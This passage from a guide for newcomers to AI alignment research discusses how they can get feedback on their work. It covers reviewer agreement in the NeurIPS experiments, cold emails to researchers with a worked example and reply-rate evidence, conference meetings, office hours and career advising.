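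The founders tried a cheaper version on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They planned to pay reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, and one reviewer per paper could earn another $100 for writing a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. With an average of 2.5 reviews, this came to about $850 a paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but after the conference reviewers were slower to respond to authors' follow-up questions and revisions. The founders suggest paying reviewers for the whole exchange, though they can't tell how much the conference deadline sped up the first reports.

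The journal protects unknown authors less than a double-blind workshop does. Under the plan, reviewers see the author's name, while their own names stay hidden unless the paper is accepted. Every submission must already be posted under the author's name on one of a few standard preprint sites. On the largest of these, arXiv, a first-time author may need an endorsement from an established one, so a learner might still have to write to a stranger. An author whose paper is rejected can publish the conversation with the reviewers, which gives some recourse against a careless review.

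### When two committees judge the same paper

NeurIPS has twice tested whether a second set of reviewers would reach the same decision on a paper, which matters to an author who has been rejected. In 2014 the organisers of the conference, then called NIPS, picked 10% of submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with about five times as many papers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

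The 2014 counts below come from *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*. The 2021 counts are calculated from the disagreement rate that Beygelzimer and colleagues report and the totals in NeurIPS's *2021 Conference*, which gives 206 acceptance recommendations from one set of committees and 195 from the other.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two verdicts | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | about 99 |
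| Committees disagreed | 43 (26%) | about 203 (23%) |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | about 580 |
| Disagreement if decisions were random | 37.5% | about 35% |

The committees rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed by chance, which makes disagreement on 23% of papers more significant than it may sound. The last row allows for this. If each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers in 2014, they would have disagreed on 37.5% of them (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). The real committees disagreed 31% less often than that, according to NeurIPS (2021), and those in 2021 disagreed 35% less often than chance.

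In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, so running the process again would have replaced about half of the conference programme.

In 2021, a paper had about a 23% chance of acceptance by any one committee. If one committee had rejected it, the chance that the other had accepted it was about 15% (203 of 1,363 rejections), compared with about 49% if the first had accepted it. A rejection therefore lowered the chance of acceptance by the other committee by eight percentage points, while an acceptance raised it by 26. Authors learned less from a rejection than from an acceptance because most papers were likely to be rejected anyway.

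These figures are a rough guide for workshop authors, because workshops may accept a larger share of papers and use fewer reviewers, and most NeurIPS authors are professional researchers. NeurIPS also warns that the experiment may have changed how authors behaved, which could have skewed the 2021 results somewhat. Still, nothing suggests that workshop reviewers, who have less time and shorter papers, agree much more often than these committees did.

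Carelessness is only part of why reviewers disagree. An article in Communications of the ACM reports that co-authors also disagree with each other about the quality of their own papers. It suggests that there may be no objectively right answer, which fits the weak agreement among researchers who scored safety proposals and economics papers. Three outside reviewers who spend an afternoon on a paper are therefore unlikely to settle how good it is.

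However, the experiments compared only decisions, and a review also contains comments. Two committees can notice the same missing control and still reach different decisions on a paper, because one thinks the flaw is fatal and the other thinks it is fixable. An author should therefore consider the comments separately from the decision and, as with an AI model's review, start with the objections they can check.

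A review is also useful when the reviewer misunderstood the paper. If the reviewer says the author never tried a random pattern, but that control is on page three, the next reader may miss it too, and the author can move the result into the abstract. In 2021, a rejected paper had about a one-in-seven chance of being accepted by a second committee that read the same text. The author of a rejected paper can use the reviews to revise it before another committee reads it.

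## Cold emails to researchers

A learner can send a cold email, a message to someone they have never been in touch with, on any day of the year. They can choose the person who knows the problem best, though that person hasn't agreed to read anything. At workshops and hackathons, the organisers decide which reviewers or judges read the learner's work.

### The first minute

Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in a September 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he gets more cold emails than he has time to answer. He looks at each one briefly, and there is a decent chance he will reply if he can do so within a minute. He sets a high bar for replies that would take longer. He advises senders to assume that the reader will stop at an unpredictable point, and so to put the most important information first.

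Before opening an email, a researcher sees only the sender's name, the subject line and perhaps a few words of text, and many emails are never opened. Smirnova, Shannon and Teplitskiy (2025), in *The effect of trainee career intentions on mentor’s interest in the trainee*, emailed 2,442 American life scientists as an invented student. Of the 2,202 emails that didn't bounce, the recipients apparently never opened 804, or 37%. The subject line, "Prospective PhD student interested in your work", would have suited any life scientist. A subject line about the recipient's own method might get more emails opened, though the experiment didn't test this.

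A specific question takes the least effort to answer. If the sender also wants comments on something longer, Nanda likes a one-paragraph summary with a link to the document, which he can open if he is interested. He won't read a 3,000-word email. People who ask him for mentorship get a standard reply telling them to apply to MATS.

Vague requests are hard to answer even for someone who wants to help. In a comment under Anaeli V.'s *So You Want to Contribute to AI Governance Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, who was reviewing applications from AI governance researchers, says that when junior people ask him about a project idea, it is usually too broad for him to tell whether it is good. They have usually spent less than half an hour on it. He suggests first spending a couple of hours reading the literature, writing a detailed plan and testing its riskiest parts, though he wasn't sure he would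 insist on that much.

Senders can also make it easy to reply briefly. One commenter under *Guidelines for cold messaging people* tells experts that even the names of some relevant authors would help, and often gets a brief but valuable reply. Another remembers reading about a student who wanted to interview a writer for a class project. The student drafted the whole interview, including the writer's likely answers, and told her she could just correct the draft if she was short of time. The writer was delighted because it was so easy to say yes. A learner can similarly include their best guess at the answer for the researcher to confirm or correct in a few words.

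### Two message structures

Nanda and Jemima (2025), in *Advice for Sending Cold Messages to Busy People at EAG*, recommend a structure for people requesting meetings at EA Global, a series of effective altruism conferences. It has five parts:

1. The sender's background, in one or two sentences.
2. One to three pieces of evidence of the sender's ability or promise.
3. What the sender wants help with, ideally a choice they are about to make.
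4. Why this person can help, unless that is obvious.
5. A concrete question.

The aim of a cold email is to let the researcher estimate how much good a conversation would do. The sender can offer evidence other than a credential. In one example, an undergraduate has replicated a paper on how models refuse requests, tried the method on other concepts, and published both the positive and negative results.

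Schaeffer (2023), in *Advice on Sending Cold Emails*, allows only three sentences between the greeting and the signature. They state who the sender is, why they are writing to this person, and what they want. The request should take the recipient 15 minutes or less. Schaeffer reasons that people feel more obliged to help when nobody else can. He expects that a researcher asked about eigenvalues, a standard topic in algebra, would point the sender to Wikipedia. But the recipient may be the only person in the world who can answer a question about a small detail in a niche topic.

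The two email structures differ most in how they treat evidence of ability. Nanda and Jemima give it its own part of the email, and Nanda says he finds it helpful when people boast. Schaeffer allows only a few relevant details about the sender. He also requires senders to explain why they chose this recipient, which Nanda and Jemima make optional.

These differences make sense because the senders want different things. Someone deciding whether to spend half an hour with a stranger at a conference wants to know who that person is, but a good question about a paper is worth answering whoever asks it. Schaeffer's structure is the better starting point for requesting a critique of a small experiment, since the experiment already shows what the learner can do. His 15 minutes is much longer than Nanda's one minute, but a learner can allow for both by asking a one-minute question and linking to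 a document that takes 15 minutes to read.

### An example for a small result

Suppose the learner with the honesty experiment has written it up in two pages. The method came from a post whose first author is a researcher called Dana. The learner could send Dana this:

> Subject: Did steering for honesty shorten your answers too?
>
> Hi Dana,
>
> I'm a software engineer learning alignment research in the evenings. I tried the steering method from your March post on a 3B open model, and the share of answers with no false statement rose by 13 points. But the steered answers were 40% shorter, and when I capped the length, the gain fell to 5 points (63% to 68% on 600 questions).
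>
> Did your steered answers get shorter too? My guess is yes, in which case I'll write this up as a possible flaw in the method. If not, I'll look for a bug in my code first.
>
> A one-word answer would help a lot. The plot, code and a two-page write-up are here: [link]. If you have ten minutes, I'm least sure about how I scored the answers, on page 2.
>
> Thanks for publishing your code, which saved me about a week.
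>
> Jo

This email is under 150 words and takes 30 to 45 seconds to read. The subject line is the question, so Dana could answer it without reading the rest. From the first sentence, Dana can tell how much to explain. The next two sentences show that Jo got the method working, noticed a problem and tested it, which is the evidence of ability that Nanda and Jemima recommend.

Dana can probably answer the main question from memory, and few other people can answer it. Jo's guess and the two possible next steps show that the answer will change what Jo does. They also make the message sound less like an accusation, since Jo admits the fault may be in their own code. The offer to read page 2 is separate, so Dana can ignore it without ignoring the email. Jo doesn't ask for a call, mentorship or general thoughts.

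In Schaeffer's form, the email would be: "I'm a software engineer who tried your honesty-steering method on a 3B model. The steered answers were 40% shorter, which seems to explain most of the gain. Did yours get shorter too?" This is even easier to answer, but without a link to the work, Dana can't check it for other mistakes. Jo could send the link after Dana replies.

Detailed emails risk revealing that the sender has misunderstood the research. Vinitsky, a researcher who wrote a guide to cold emails, tells people not to worry much about this. He thinks an unkind response is a useful sign of whom to avoid. He also warns that promising to do work just to get a reply is manipulative.

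### Evidence on reply rates

Nobody appears to have measured how often alignment researchers reply to cold emails asking for feedback. The closest evidence is people's recollections and experiments that used fictional students.

Vinitsky reports his own record with cold emails and says a 10% response rate wouldn't be unusual. Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, describes how NeurIPS and ICML authors responded to requests for paid interviews. In a comment on *Lessons After a Couple Months of Trying to Do ML Research* (RowanWang, 2022), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah recalls asking professors for calls when he was an undergraduate.

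*What Happens Before* (Milkman, Akinola and Chugh, 2015) reports the experiment that covered the most universities. In it, 6,548 professors at 259 American universities received emails from supposed students who hoped to discuss research before applying for a doctorate. *Racial Bias in Academia* (Goldsmith, MacKenzie and Wynter, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 7,240 academics at eight Australian universities.

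| Source | Sender and request | Share who replied |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | Postdoctoral fellow offering AI researchers a paid interview | Usually under 5%, from memory |
| Vinitsky | Researcher asking about papers and possible projects | About 10% earlier in his career, about 25% now |
| Shah, under RowanWang | Berkeley undergraduate asking Berkeley professors for a call about Zika, outside his own field | About 30% |
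| Smirnova and colleagues | Invented student asking life scientists about mentorship | 37% of delivered emails |
| Goldsmith and colleagues | Invented student asking academics about supervision | 43% within 24 hours |
| Milkman and colleagues | Invented student asking professors for a meeting | 67% within a week |

None of these people asked a stranger to read and criticise their work. Choosing doctoral students is part of a professor's job, and a good student may work with the professor for years. An unaffiliated learner offers much less in return. The invented students in Australia and in Smirnova and colleagues' experiment also wrote from university addresses, which most unaffiliated learners don't have.

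The experiments count any personal reply, including a refusal. Smirnova and colleagues read 162 of their replies, and in just over half, the sender agreed to talk. This implies that about one in five delivered emails led to an offer to talk.

The evidence is also old. The Australian emails went out in June 2017, and Smirnova and colleagues' in December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Anyone can now produce a fluent, seemingly personal email in seconds, so researchers may have become more suspicious of such emails. Gates's recipients are the most like alignment researchers, but they were asked for an interview, which takes far longer than a one-minute question. A learner with a specific question might plan for a reply rate of 10%, or 5% to be cautious, but both figures are guesses.

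Reply rates also depend on the sender's name. Milkman and colleagues sent emails that differed only in the student's name and whether the student asked to meet that day or the following week. In engineering and computer science, women and ethnic minorities together had a reply rate about 11 percentage points lower than white men when asking to meet the following week. Goldsmith and colleagues also found a racial gap, of 7 points, but women had a slightly higher reply rate than men.

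The racial gap in Australia grew to 9 points when the researchers counted only positive replies. At those rates, someone with a non-white name would have to send about five emails to get as many positive replies as someone with a white name gets from four. Vinitsky acknowledges that people with names like his get better responses, and says he doesn't know what to do about it. For learners whose names draw fewer replies, a low reply rate is even weaker evidence about the quality of their work.

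### Writing to several people

If each email independently has a chance p of getting a reply, the chance of at least one reply from n emails is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten emails with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one reply, and twenty with a 5% chance each give 64%. In both cases the sender gets one reply on average, but gets none about a third of the time.

| Reply rate | 5 emails | 10 emails | 20 emails |
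|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 25% | 76% | 94% | 99.7% |

In the invented example near the start, the first email takes four hours, each further one takes half an hour, and an answer saves 50 hours. At a 10% reply rate, a single email would save on average only 1.25 hours for each hour spent, but ten would save about 3.8. At a 5% reply rate, twenty emails would save about 2.4. Writing to several people is therefore worthwhile even if most of them don't answer.

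The formula, which treats replies as independent, overstates the chance of getting one if every email has the same flaw. Suppose the message sent to everyone has a 50% chance of being clear, with a 20% reply rate, and a 50% chance of being so confusing that nobody answers. The average reply rate is still 10%, but the chance of at least one reply from ten emails falls from 65% to 45%. A learner therefore does better to send three or four emails, wait a week, and rewrite the opening before sending more.

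Sending everyone the same generic email lowers the reply rate. Vinitsky says that generic emails have approximately no chance of a response. Perhaps only twenty people know the learner's problem well, and after emailing them all, the learner would have nobody new to ask. Twenty tailored emails with a 10% reply rate would give an 88% chance of at least one reply. Even with a 1% reply rate, twenty generic emails would give an 18% chance, and the learner would need 200 suitable readers to raise that to 87%.

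Recipients may also notice that the same email went to other people. The *Guidelines for cold messaging people* post began with an email from a stranger containing five to ten hard questions. A commenter had received the same email and thought it rude that the sender hadn't mentioned writing to others. Another commenter pointed out that senders who do this probably get fewer replies. In Goldsmith and colleagues' experiment, staff at one university noticed the identical messages within a day, and the researchers had to stop collecting data.

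When a learner sends the same email to several researchers, telling them so is more honest than hiding it, but each recipient might then leave the reply to somebody else. Asking each researcher a different question about their own work avoids both problems. It also limits how many emails the learner can write, because they have to read each researcher's work first.

### Willingness to help strangers

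People who are nervous about asking for help tend to expect too many refusals. In Flynn and Lake's experiments in *If you need help, just ask* (2008), people underestimated the chance that others would agree to a direct request by as much as 50%. In *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, Zhao and Epley cite similar results for requests ranging from borrowing a phone to vandalising a library book. One explanation is that people asking for help don't realise how awkward others find it to say no.

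In an experiment by Mahdi Roghanizad and Vanessa Bohns, 45 people each asked ten strangers for help, and requests made face to face were 34 times more effective than requests by email (Western News, 2017). According to Entrepreneur, the people asking had underestimated their success in person but overestimated it by email. *Ask in person* (Roghanizad and Bohns, 2017) suggests that senders don't appreciate how suspicious an emailed request looks to a stranger.

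The encouraging results therefore probably don't carry over to cold emails, but neither does the finding that asking in person is 34 times as effective. Milkman and colleagues got replies from 67% of professors, so asking in person could have been at most 1.5 times as effective. Roghanizad and Bohns studied students, and the Association for Psychological Science's *You’re Less Persuasive Than You Think Over Email* reports their caution that working adults may behave differently. Their request was to fill in a questionnaire, which had nothing to do with the recipient's own work. A specific question with a link to working code gives a researcher less reason for suspicion. Learners who can ask in person, for instance at a conference, should still do so.

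Some people enjoy hearing from strangers. Sam Anschell, in *Strangers calling*, estimates that over three years he had calls or meetings with about 550 people and written exchanges with about 1,000 more, and he encourages others to do the same. He hasn't seen any of these conversations seem to be a major cause of a career change, though about 40% of people said they felt more motivated afterwards. He has a junior role and mostly gives career advice, which takes less preparation than criticising an experiment.

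### Choosing recipients

Nanda thinks people too often write to the most prominent person in an area, who gets the most email and has the least time. He recommends emailing a paper's first author rather than the senior academic listed last. For mentorship or advice, he suggests people who joined a team in the last six months.

The experiments provide some evidence that less established researchers reply more often, but the differences are small. Milkman and colleagues found that assistant professors were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to reply than full professors. Smirnova and colleagues found slightly lower reply rates at more prestigious institutions, but the result was only weakly significant. Neither study compared famous researchers with people just starting out, where the difference could be much larger.

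First authors are also often better at judging whether work is correct, because they usually ran the experiments and remember what went wrong. They may be less able to judge whether a direction is worth months of work. Senior researchers have seen more projects succeed and fail, but a quick opinion from one of them isn't very reliable, as the disagreements over safety proposals showed. For the honesty experiment, a learner might email six first authors and two senior researchers, with a narrower question for the senior ones. Nanda and Jemima likewise suggest contacting people with a range of workloads and letting them decide for themselves.

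One commenter on the *Guidelines* post didn't want strangers to contact them uninvited. The post's author replied that their own address was on their website because they were generally happy to hear from people. Papers usually include an author's email address too, and a commenter under RowanWang's post called answering questions about one's papers "kind of a professional duty". RowanWang, who was 17 at the time, advised learners to request calls with researchers whose papers they liked. He was collaborating with a research group as a result of one such call.

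### Silence and follow-ups

Getting no reply to a cold email is usually no evidence about the quality of the work. In Smirnova and colleagues' experiment, 58% of the delivered emails that got no answer had apparently never been opened. The true share may be somewhat lower, because tracking software can miss an opening when a mail program blocks images. Spam filters also stop some emails. At one of the Australian universities that Goldsmith and colleagues emailed, about 4.5% of academics replied, compared with 48% to 54% at the others, a difference they attribute to that university's filter. They were sending about one email a second, so a single message from a learner is less likely to be blocked.

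A run of unanswered emails is only slightly more informative. Someone with a true reply rate of 5% will get no replies to ten emails 60% of the time, compared with 35% at a rate of 10% and 6% at a rate of 25%. Ten unanswered emails therefore suggest that the learner's reply rate is lower than Vinitsky's current one, but they don't show whether the emails are bad or just ordinary.

Replies usually come quickly. Of the replies Milkman and colleagues received within a week, 95% arrived in the first 48 hours and 0.4% on the last day. But in a study that followed how 19 academics handled enquiries about doctoral supervision over six weeks, some applicants waited weeks for a rejection (Times Higher Education, 2024). It is reasonable to write to someone else after a week.

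None of these experiments tested follow-ups. One follow-up after a week still seems worthwhile, because it will be the first message many recipients notice. It should be shorter than the original and, as in a chat channel, add something new. If it gets no answer, the learner can move on without embarrassment. Vinitsky says people will forget the email unless the sender was rude or got angry at not getting a reply.

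A learner whose request is refused can still make another one later. Newark and colleagues suspected that people often wrongly assume that someone who refused them once will refuse again. A researcher who had no time to read a plan in May might be happy to answer one question in July.

Reporting back on what came of an answer helps, as it does in a chat community. Anschell finds updates motivating, but only about 10% of the people he spoke to came back with updates or further questions.

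### What experts may not know

Even a learner who gets several good replies can end up duplicating someone's work. Anaeli V., who has a background in policy and international relations, wanted to do independent research on AI governance or biosecurity. They contacted researchers whose fellowship projects matched their experience, and found them thoughtful and willing to help. Anaeli then chose a question about AI and biosecurity from a published list, defined its scope and mapped the regulations, while staying in touch with experts.

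They had already worked out how to organise the research when they learned that someone at another organisation was working on a nearly identical topic. That work wasn't public, and none of the experts had known about it. Each expert could describe their own projects, but none knew about all the work in the field.

Scher was less worried about the overlap. He wrote that similar work by someone else wouldn't count much against a job applicant, as long as the applicant had made their own contribution. He added that independent attempts at a question often improve the overall result. Anaeli V. replied that they had done only preparatory work, so their version wouldn't have been different enough to be worth finishing.

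This is one case, and Anaeli V. says they may have been unlucky. But a researcher's approval of an idea is weak evidence that nobody else is working on it, so it is worth asking the researcher directly, "Do you know of anyone working on this, including work that isn't public yet? If not, who would?" The learner can then write to the organisations most likely to have such a project. In global health, Anaeli V. had more success working with an organisation that already knew how it would use the research.

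Public lists of research questions could also help, but they go out of date. Anaeli V. suggests that anyone who takes a question from a list should leave a dated comment on it, so the next person can ask whether the work is still going on.

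## Conference meetings, office hours and career advising

A researcher might spend one minute on a stranger's email, but someone who agrees to meet usually gives half an hour. They can ask what the learner meant and answer questions about why they doubt a result. Career advisers mostly can't criticise an experiment the way researchers at conferences can, but they know which programmes are open and who is hiring.

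The terms below come mainly from the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*, 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career* and a volunteer notice from AI Safety Quest, a group that helps newcomers enter the field.

| | EA Global | 80,000 Hours | AI Safety Quest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the learner meets | Other attendees, including some researchers | A professional career adviser | A volunteer |
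| Who gets in | Mainly people acting on effective altruist ideas | People the advisers expect to help most, especially with work on AI risk | Newcomers to AI safety |
| Booking | Apply, then request meetings in an app | Ten-minute form | Request a call |
| Length | Usually half an hour | Roughly half an hour | 30 minutes |
| Waiting time | About two weeks for a decision, then until the conference | About two weeks for a decision | No published figure |
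| Cost | $500, with free and reduced tickets | Free | Free |
| Applicants turned away | 16% in 2024 | About half in 2021 | No published figure |

### Meetings at conferences

EA Global covers causes from global poverty to animal welfare, and its organisers set no quota for AI safety, but it is large. According to *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025), 1,596 people came that June and probably held more than 10,000 meetings, or about a dozen each. Attendees get access to the conference app a week or two beforehand, read each other's profiles and send meeting requests. In *10 Years of EA Global*, Charlotte Darnell, who has been to ten of the conferences, describes people filling their schedules with one-on-ones to find jobs, collaborators or feedback on projects.

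Most applicants get in. The Centre for Effective Altruism turned away about 24% of applicants in 2022 and 2023, and 16% in 2024. It doesn't seem to have published a rate for 2026, but Solar (2026) wrote in *David Solar's quick takes* that the London conference had already received more applications than the year before.

One person reads each EA Global application, and one or two others look at borderline cases. They may refuse someone who mainly wants to learn or socialise, or whose plan is only a general aim, such as starting an AI safety organisation. A learner can avoid this by naming the experiment, the decision that depends on it, and the kind of researcher who could help. Mid-career applicants with relevant experience need less background in effective altruism. An acceptance covers all of that year's EA Global conferences, and people who are refused can try again after the deadline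 for the event they applied for.

Students and people looking for work can request a free ticket, but travel is often the larger expense. In 2024, 216 people cancelled because they couldn't afford to attend. The next EA Global starts in San Francisco on 19 March 2027, so someone who finishes a graph in early December 2026 would wait fifteen weeks. Regional conferences, called EAGx, are more frequent and admit a wider range of people. One-day EA Summits are even more frequent, but they are a poor place to look for a critique because most attendees are new to the ideas.

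A weekend conference might take 30 hours including travel, on top of the four-hour write-up in the earlier example. If the learner meets four researchers, and each has a one-in-four chance of changing the learner's plan, the chance that at least one does is 68%. Ten cold emails with a 10% reply rate take 8.5 hours in all and have a 22% chance of changing the plan. The conference takes four times as long and is about three times as likely to change the plan, but the learner also has to pay for the ticket and the flight.

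Some conferences are only about AI safety. The Technical AI Safety Conference, held in Oxford in May 2026, was free and welcomed people regardless of experience, according to *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, takes expressions of interest for its Alignment Workshops, which it scheduled for London and Seoul in 2026.

Large conferences may also have speed meetings, which are short conversations with random partners. Taymon, in *Taymon's quick takes*, understood that EA Global used this format for its biggest subjects, including AI safety. A few minutes is too short for a critique, but long enough to practise explaining an experiment and to find someone worth meeting for longer.

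### Office hours

Office hours are times set aside for anyone who books or turns up. Few alignment researchers seem to offer them to the public. In March 2026, *Advisors*, AISafety.com's list of free advisers, listed 19 people and services as active, 15 of which advised on careers or ways to contribute. Only one, Gurkenglas, offered advice on alignment research itself, along with maths and coding, and was generally happy to have several calls. Gurkenglas is also among those thanked for finding errors in the memorisation paper that circulated on EleutherAI's Discord.

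The Moonshot Alignment Program's *Advisors* page has booking links for several people, including a research assistant who looks for weaknesses in AI safety tests. Appointments open when the advisers have time. *AI Office Hours* (Shagun, 2025) offers free conversations about AI and machine learning in general, and increased from four to six sessions a month in January 2026 because of demand. These conversations could help a learner with a training bug or a doubtful statistic, but perhaps not with deciding whether an honesty experiment matters.

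The hosts of one AI safety coworking day at Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, came from Manifund, 80,000 Hours and a whistleblower initiative. They are good people to ask about funding, reaching an audience or reporting wrongdoing. *AI Safety & Biosecurity Career Pivot Office Hours*, also at Mox, promised next steps or an introduction. None of these hosts appears to publish waiting times or the share of requests they refuse. A host's past work is the best guide to what they can judge, and it takes five minutes to look up.

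### Career advising

In its 2026 job advert *Open position*, 80,000 Hours says its advisers each have 10 to 12 conversations a week, largely about AI safety. It expects new advisers to know two or three areas well enough within a year to push back credibly on senior people working in them. An adviser might spot a weak research plan in one of those areas. But 80,000 Hours also warns that callers often know their own field better than the adviser does, and advisers are mostly valuable for knowing about jobs, programmes and people.

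80,000 Hours' *Our advisors want to talk with more people than ever before* (2022) reports that the team spoke to about half of its applicants in 2021, which seems to be the most recent acceptance rate available. The rate may be lower now. 80,000 Hours has based its admission criteria on over 20,000 applications and over 6,000 calls, so about 30% of applicants got a call if both numbers cover the same years. Software does the initial screening, sometimes without a person checking its decision, but applicants can ask for another review. Anyone can use the organisation's AI adviser without applying, though like any other model it may tend to agree with the user.

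AI Safety Quest's volunteers each take one to four calls a week. They can point a newcomer to courses and communities, but the group doesn't present them as research reviewers.

Other services have narrower audiences. Successif advises experienced professionals, and Magnify Mentoring arranges a series of meetings for people from underrepresented backgrounds. Arkose advised machine-learning professionals and Nonlinear advised people thinking of founding an organisation, but both had stopped by March 2026.

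### A meeting about an experiment

Suppose Jo, the software engineer with the honesty experiment, has half an hour with a researcher at a conference. Two days before the meeting, Jo sends the two-page write-up, the main graph and one sentence about the decision: "I'm choosing between two more months on this and a different project on detecting sabotage." Jo also writes down their own guesses at the researcher's answers.

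The researcher may not have read any of it. Jo therefore brings the graph and spends the first three minutes on the claim, the evidence and the decision. After that, Jo mostly asks questions:

- "Which of these results do you believe least?"
- "What would make you stop this project?"
- "If you had my two months, would you spend them on this or on the sabotage project?"

Few people will tell a nervous stranger that their work is bad. If Jo asks what would make the researcher stop working on the project, the researcher can raise their worst doubt without saying that, and the answer is often something Jo can test. The researcher might say they would stop if the gain disappeared with more data. When Jo capped answer length, a five-point gain remained, but with 600 questions its margin of error is a little over five points. Using 2,400 questions would halve that margin, so they could agree that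 Jo will run that many and drop the project if the gain is below three points.

Asking the researcher to choose between two projects also makes it easier for them to be candid, because they can prefer one without condemning the other. If they still say that both sound interesting, Jo can ask them to imagine it is March and the project has failed, and to guess why. These questions are common sense, but nobody seems to have tested whether they get franker answers than "What do you think?"

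Jo saves the last five minutes to restate the researcher's strongest objection, ask whether they have understood it, and ask whether the researcher would like to see the result of the check. Half an hour is too short to go through the code, so the researcher's approval doesn't rule out a bug. The researcher's preference between the projects is also only one quick opinion, and experienced researchers agreed on such judgments barely more often than chance. Jo can ask the other researchers they meet that weekend to choose between the same projects and see whether the same reasons come up.

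### A meeting about a career

For a career call, Jo would send a CV, two or three options, and the constraints on them, such as eight months of savings and a partner who can't move. The experiment is still relevant as evidence of what Jo can do. Better questions for this call are "Which of these options would you rule out?", "Who has hired someone with my background in the last year?" and "What would I need to have finished by June for you to tell me to leave my job?"

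An adviser who has talked to hundreds of people can answer these questions better than most researchers, who may know only how they got into the field. The answers still depend on how good Jo's work is, which the adviser has to take on trust, so it makes sense for Jo to get the critique first and bring it to the adviser.

### Evidence that meetings help

Most people who have these conversations like them. After the 2025 London conference, 523 attendees rated how likely they were to recommend EA Global, giving an average of 9.07 out of 10, though two-thirds of attendees didn't answer. The Centre for Effective Altruism reports that attendees consistently rate one-on-ones among the most valuable parts of its conferences. At 80,000 Hours, 95% of advisees would recommend the service, and 76% said they had changed their plans to have more impact.

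These figures don't measure what would have happened without the advice. People tend to seek advice when they are about to make a decision, so many would have changed their plans anyway, and 80,000 Hours selects the applicants it expects to help most. Advisees also judge for themselves whether their new plan is better, often years before anyone could know. Similarly, a learner can rate a meeting ten out of ten even if it didn't help them fix a flaw in their experiment.

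James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh, members of the committee for EAGxAustralia 2023, tried a stricter test. They surveyed attendees before the September 2023 conference and about six months after it, and asked the same questions of people who had contact with effective altruism but hadn't attended. To estimate the conference's effect, they subtracted the change among non-attendees from the change among attendees. For example, if attendees made two new friends on average and non-attendees made one, the estimated effect would be one friend.

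Fodor and Tidmarsh had both sets of answers from 78 people, after about 42% of the original respondents dropped out. Of 20 numerical measures, only donations showed a significant difference, of 1,306 Australian dollars. They think this was spurious, because several people in the comparison group gave once a year and the second survey missed their donation. There was no significant difference in how many people in the community respondents knew well enough to ask a favour, which is the result most relevant to a learner who hopes to find several lasting readers at a conference.

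As organisers, Fodor and Tidmarsh had reason to hope for a better result, which makes their report more credible, but the study was small. A commenter calculated that it had only about a 23% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on the survey's scales, and would have needed around 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance. A difference that size could mean one person in five moving up a level, for example from last volunteering a few weeks ago to a few days ago. Fodor and Tidmarsh could rule out effects above about 20% on most measures, but might have missed smaller ones.

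The groups also differed from the start. Attendees had 12.9 friends in the community on average, compared with 4.9 for the others, and had applied for jobs and grants more recently. Only about 15% of attendees answered both surveys.

Averages can also hide large benefits to a few people. If one attendee in ten gained a lot, the study would have included about four of them. The Centre for Effective Altruism's events team replied that it thinks the conferences do work this way, by helping a few attendees a lot, and that it aims more for concrete changes of plan than for changes in attitude. Another commenter had been donating half his income and running a local group when discussions with others in the movement helped persuade him to switch to biosecurity. He considers this a big increase in his impact, but a survey of how often he read articles or attended events would barely have shown it.

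This defence is plausible, but it also makes the conferences' value hard to disprove by surveying ordinary attendees. Fodor and Tidmarsh suggest randomly admitting half of about sixty borderline applicants and following up both halves. Commenters objected that borderline applicants may benefit differently from everyone else, and that turning away strong applicants at random would sacrifice too much. In a 2026 comment under *CEA is growing again*, a new staff member at the Centre for Effective Altruism wrote that measuring effects on careers was a top priority, but they were still in "learning mode".

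Nobody appears to have measured whether a half-hour meeting improves a piece of research. Six months is long enough to see whether two people stay in touch, but often too short for a better experiment to become a paper. Researchers could test this directly by giving half of a group of learners a critique meeting, then having graders compare everyone's revised drafts without knowing which learners had a meeting.

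### Misreading a conversation

Learners can easily mistake encouragement for endorsement. "This sounds really promising, keep going" takes little effort to say and may be a comment on the learner's enthusiasm. Responses that take more effort, such as a second meeting, an introduction to a colleague or a request for the code, are better evidence. A learner who wants to cite someone's approval in an application should first ask that person, "May I say that you thought the method was sound?" The EA Global admissions team likes applicants to name the person who recommended them so that it can check, and that person may remember only a pleasant conversation.

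Advisers can also base their advice on a learner's CV without considering the work itself. In one public exchange, a career adviser told a self-taught learner that nothing in his study plan was in a form anyone could give feedback on. The learner had forgotten to mention that he already had a paper online, with a video explaining it. The adviser may still have been right that he should seek comments sooner. To prevent such misunderstandings, learners can put a link to their best work at the top of the form and ask at the start of the call whether the adviser has looked at it. If the adviser hasn't, advice such as "you aren't ready for research" is based on job titles and degrees.

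A bad meeting can hurt more than an unanswered email, because the researcher seems to have judged the learner in person. But the researcher may have been tired or misread a graph. If one researcher in ten is curt with everybody, a learner who has twelve meetings in a weekend has a 72% chance of meeting at least one such researcher. It is worth writing down and checking what the researcher said about the experiment, and ignoring the tone.

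Learners can infer even less about their research from being refused a meeting. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?* explains that a refusal reflects only an applicant's fit for that conference. 80,000 Hours' decision can depend on whether an adviser knows of a suitable job or contact that month. Neither organisation asks an expert to review the applicant's experiments before deciding.

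## What fellowship applications ask for and send back

Some fellowships ask researchers to read an applicant's ideas before deciding whom to accept. Applicants submit a CV, essays, research proposals and work tests, which are timed tasks that imitate the work they would do. They find out which stage they reached and sometimes get a test score, but they rarely get comments on what they wrote.

Most people apply to fellowships to get a place rather than feedback, but applying is also one of the few ways an unaffiliated learner can be compared with hundreds of other newcomers. A full application can take as long as a small experiment.

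### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

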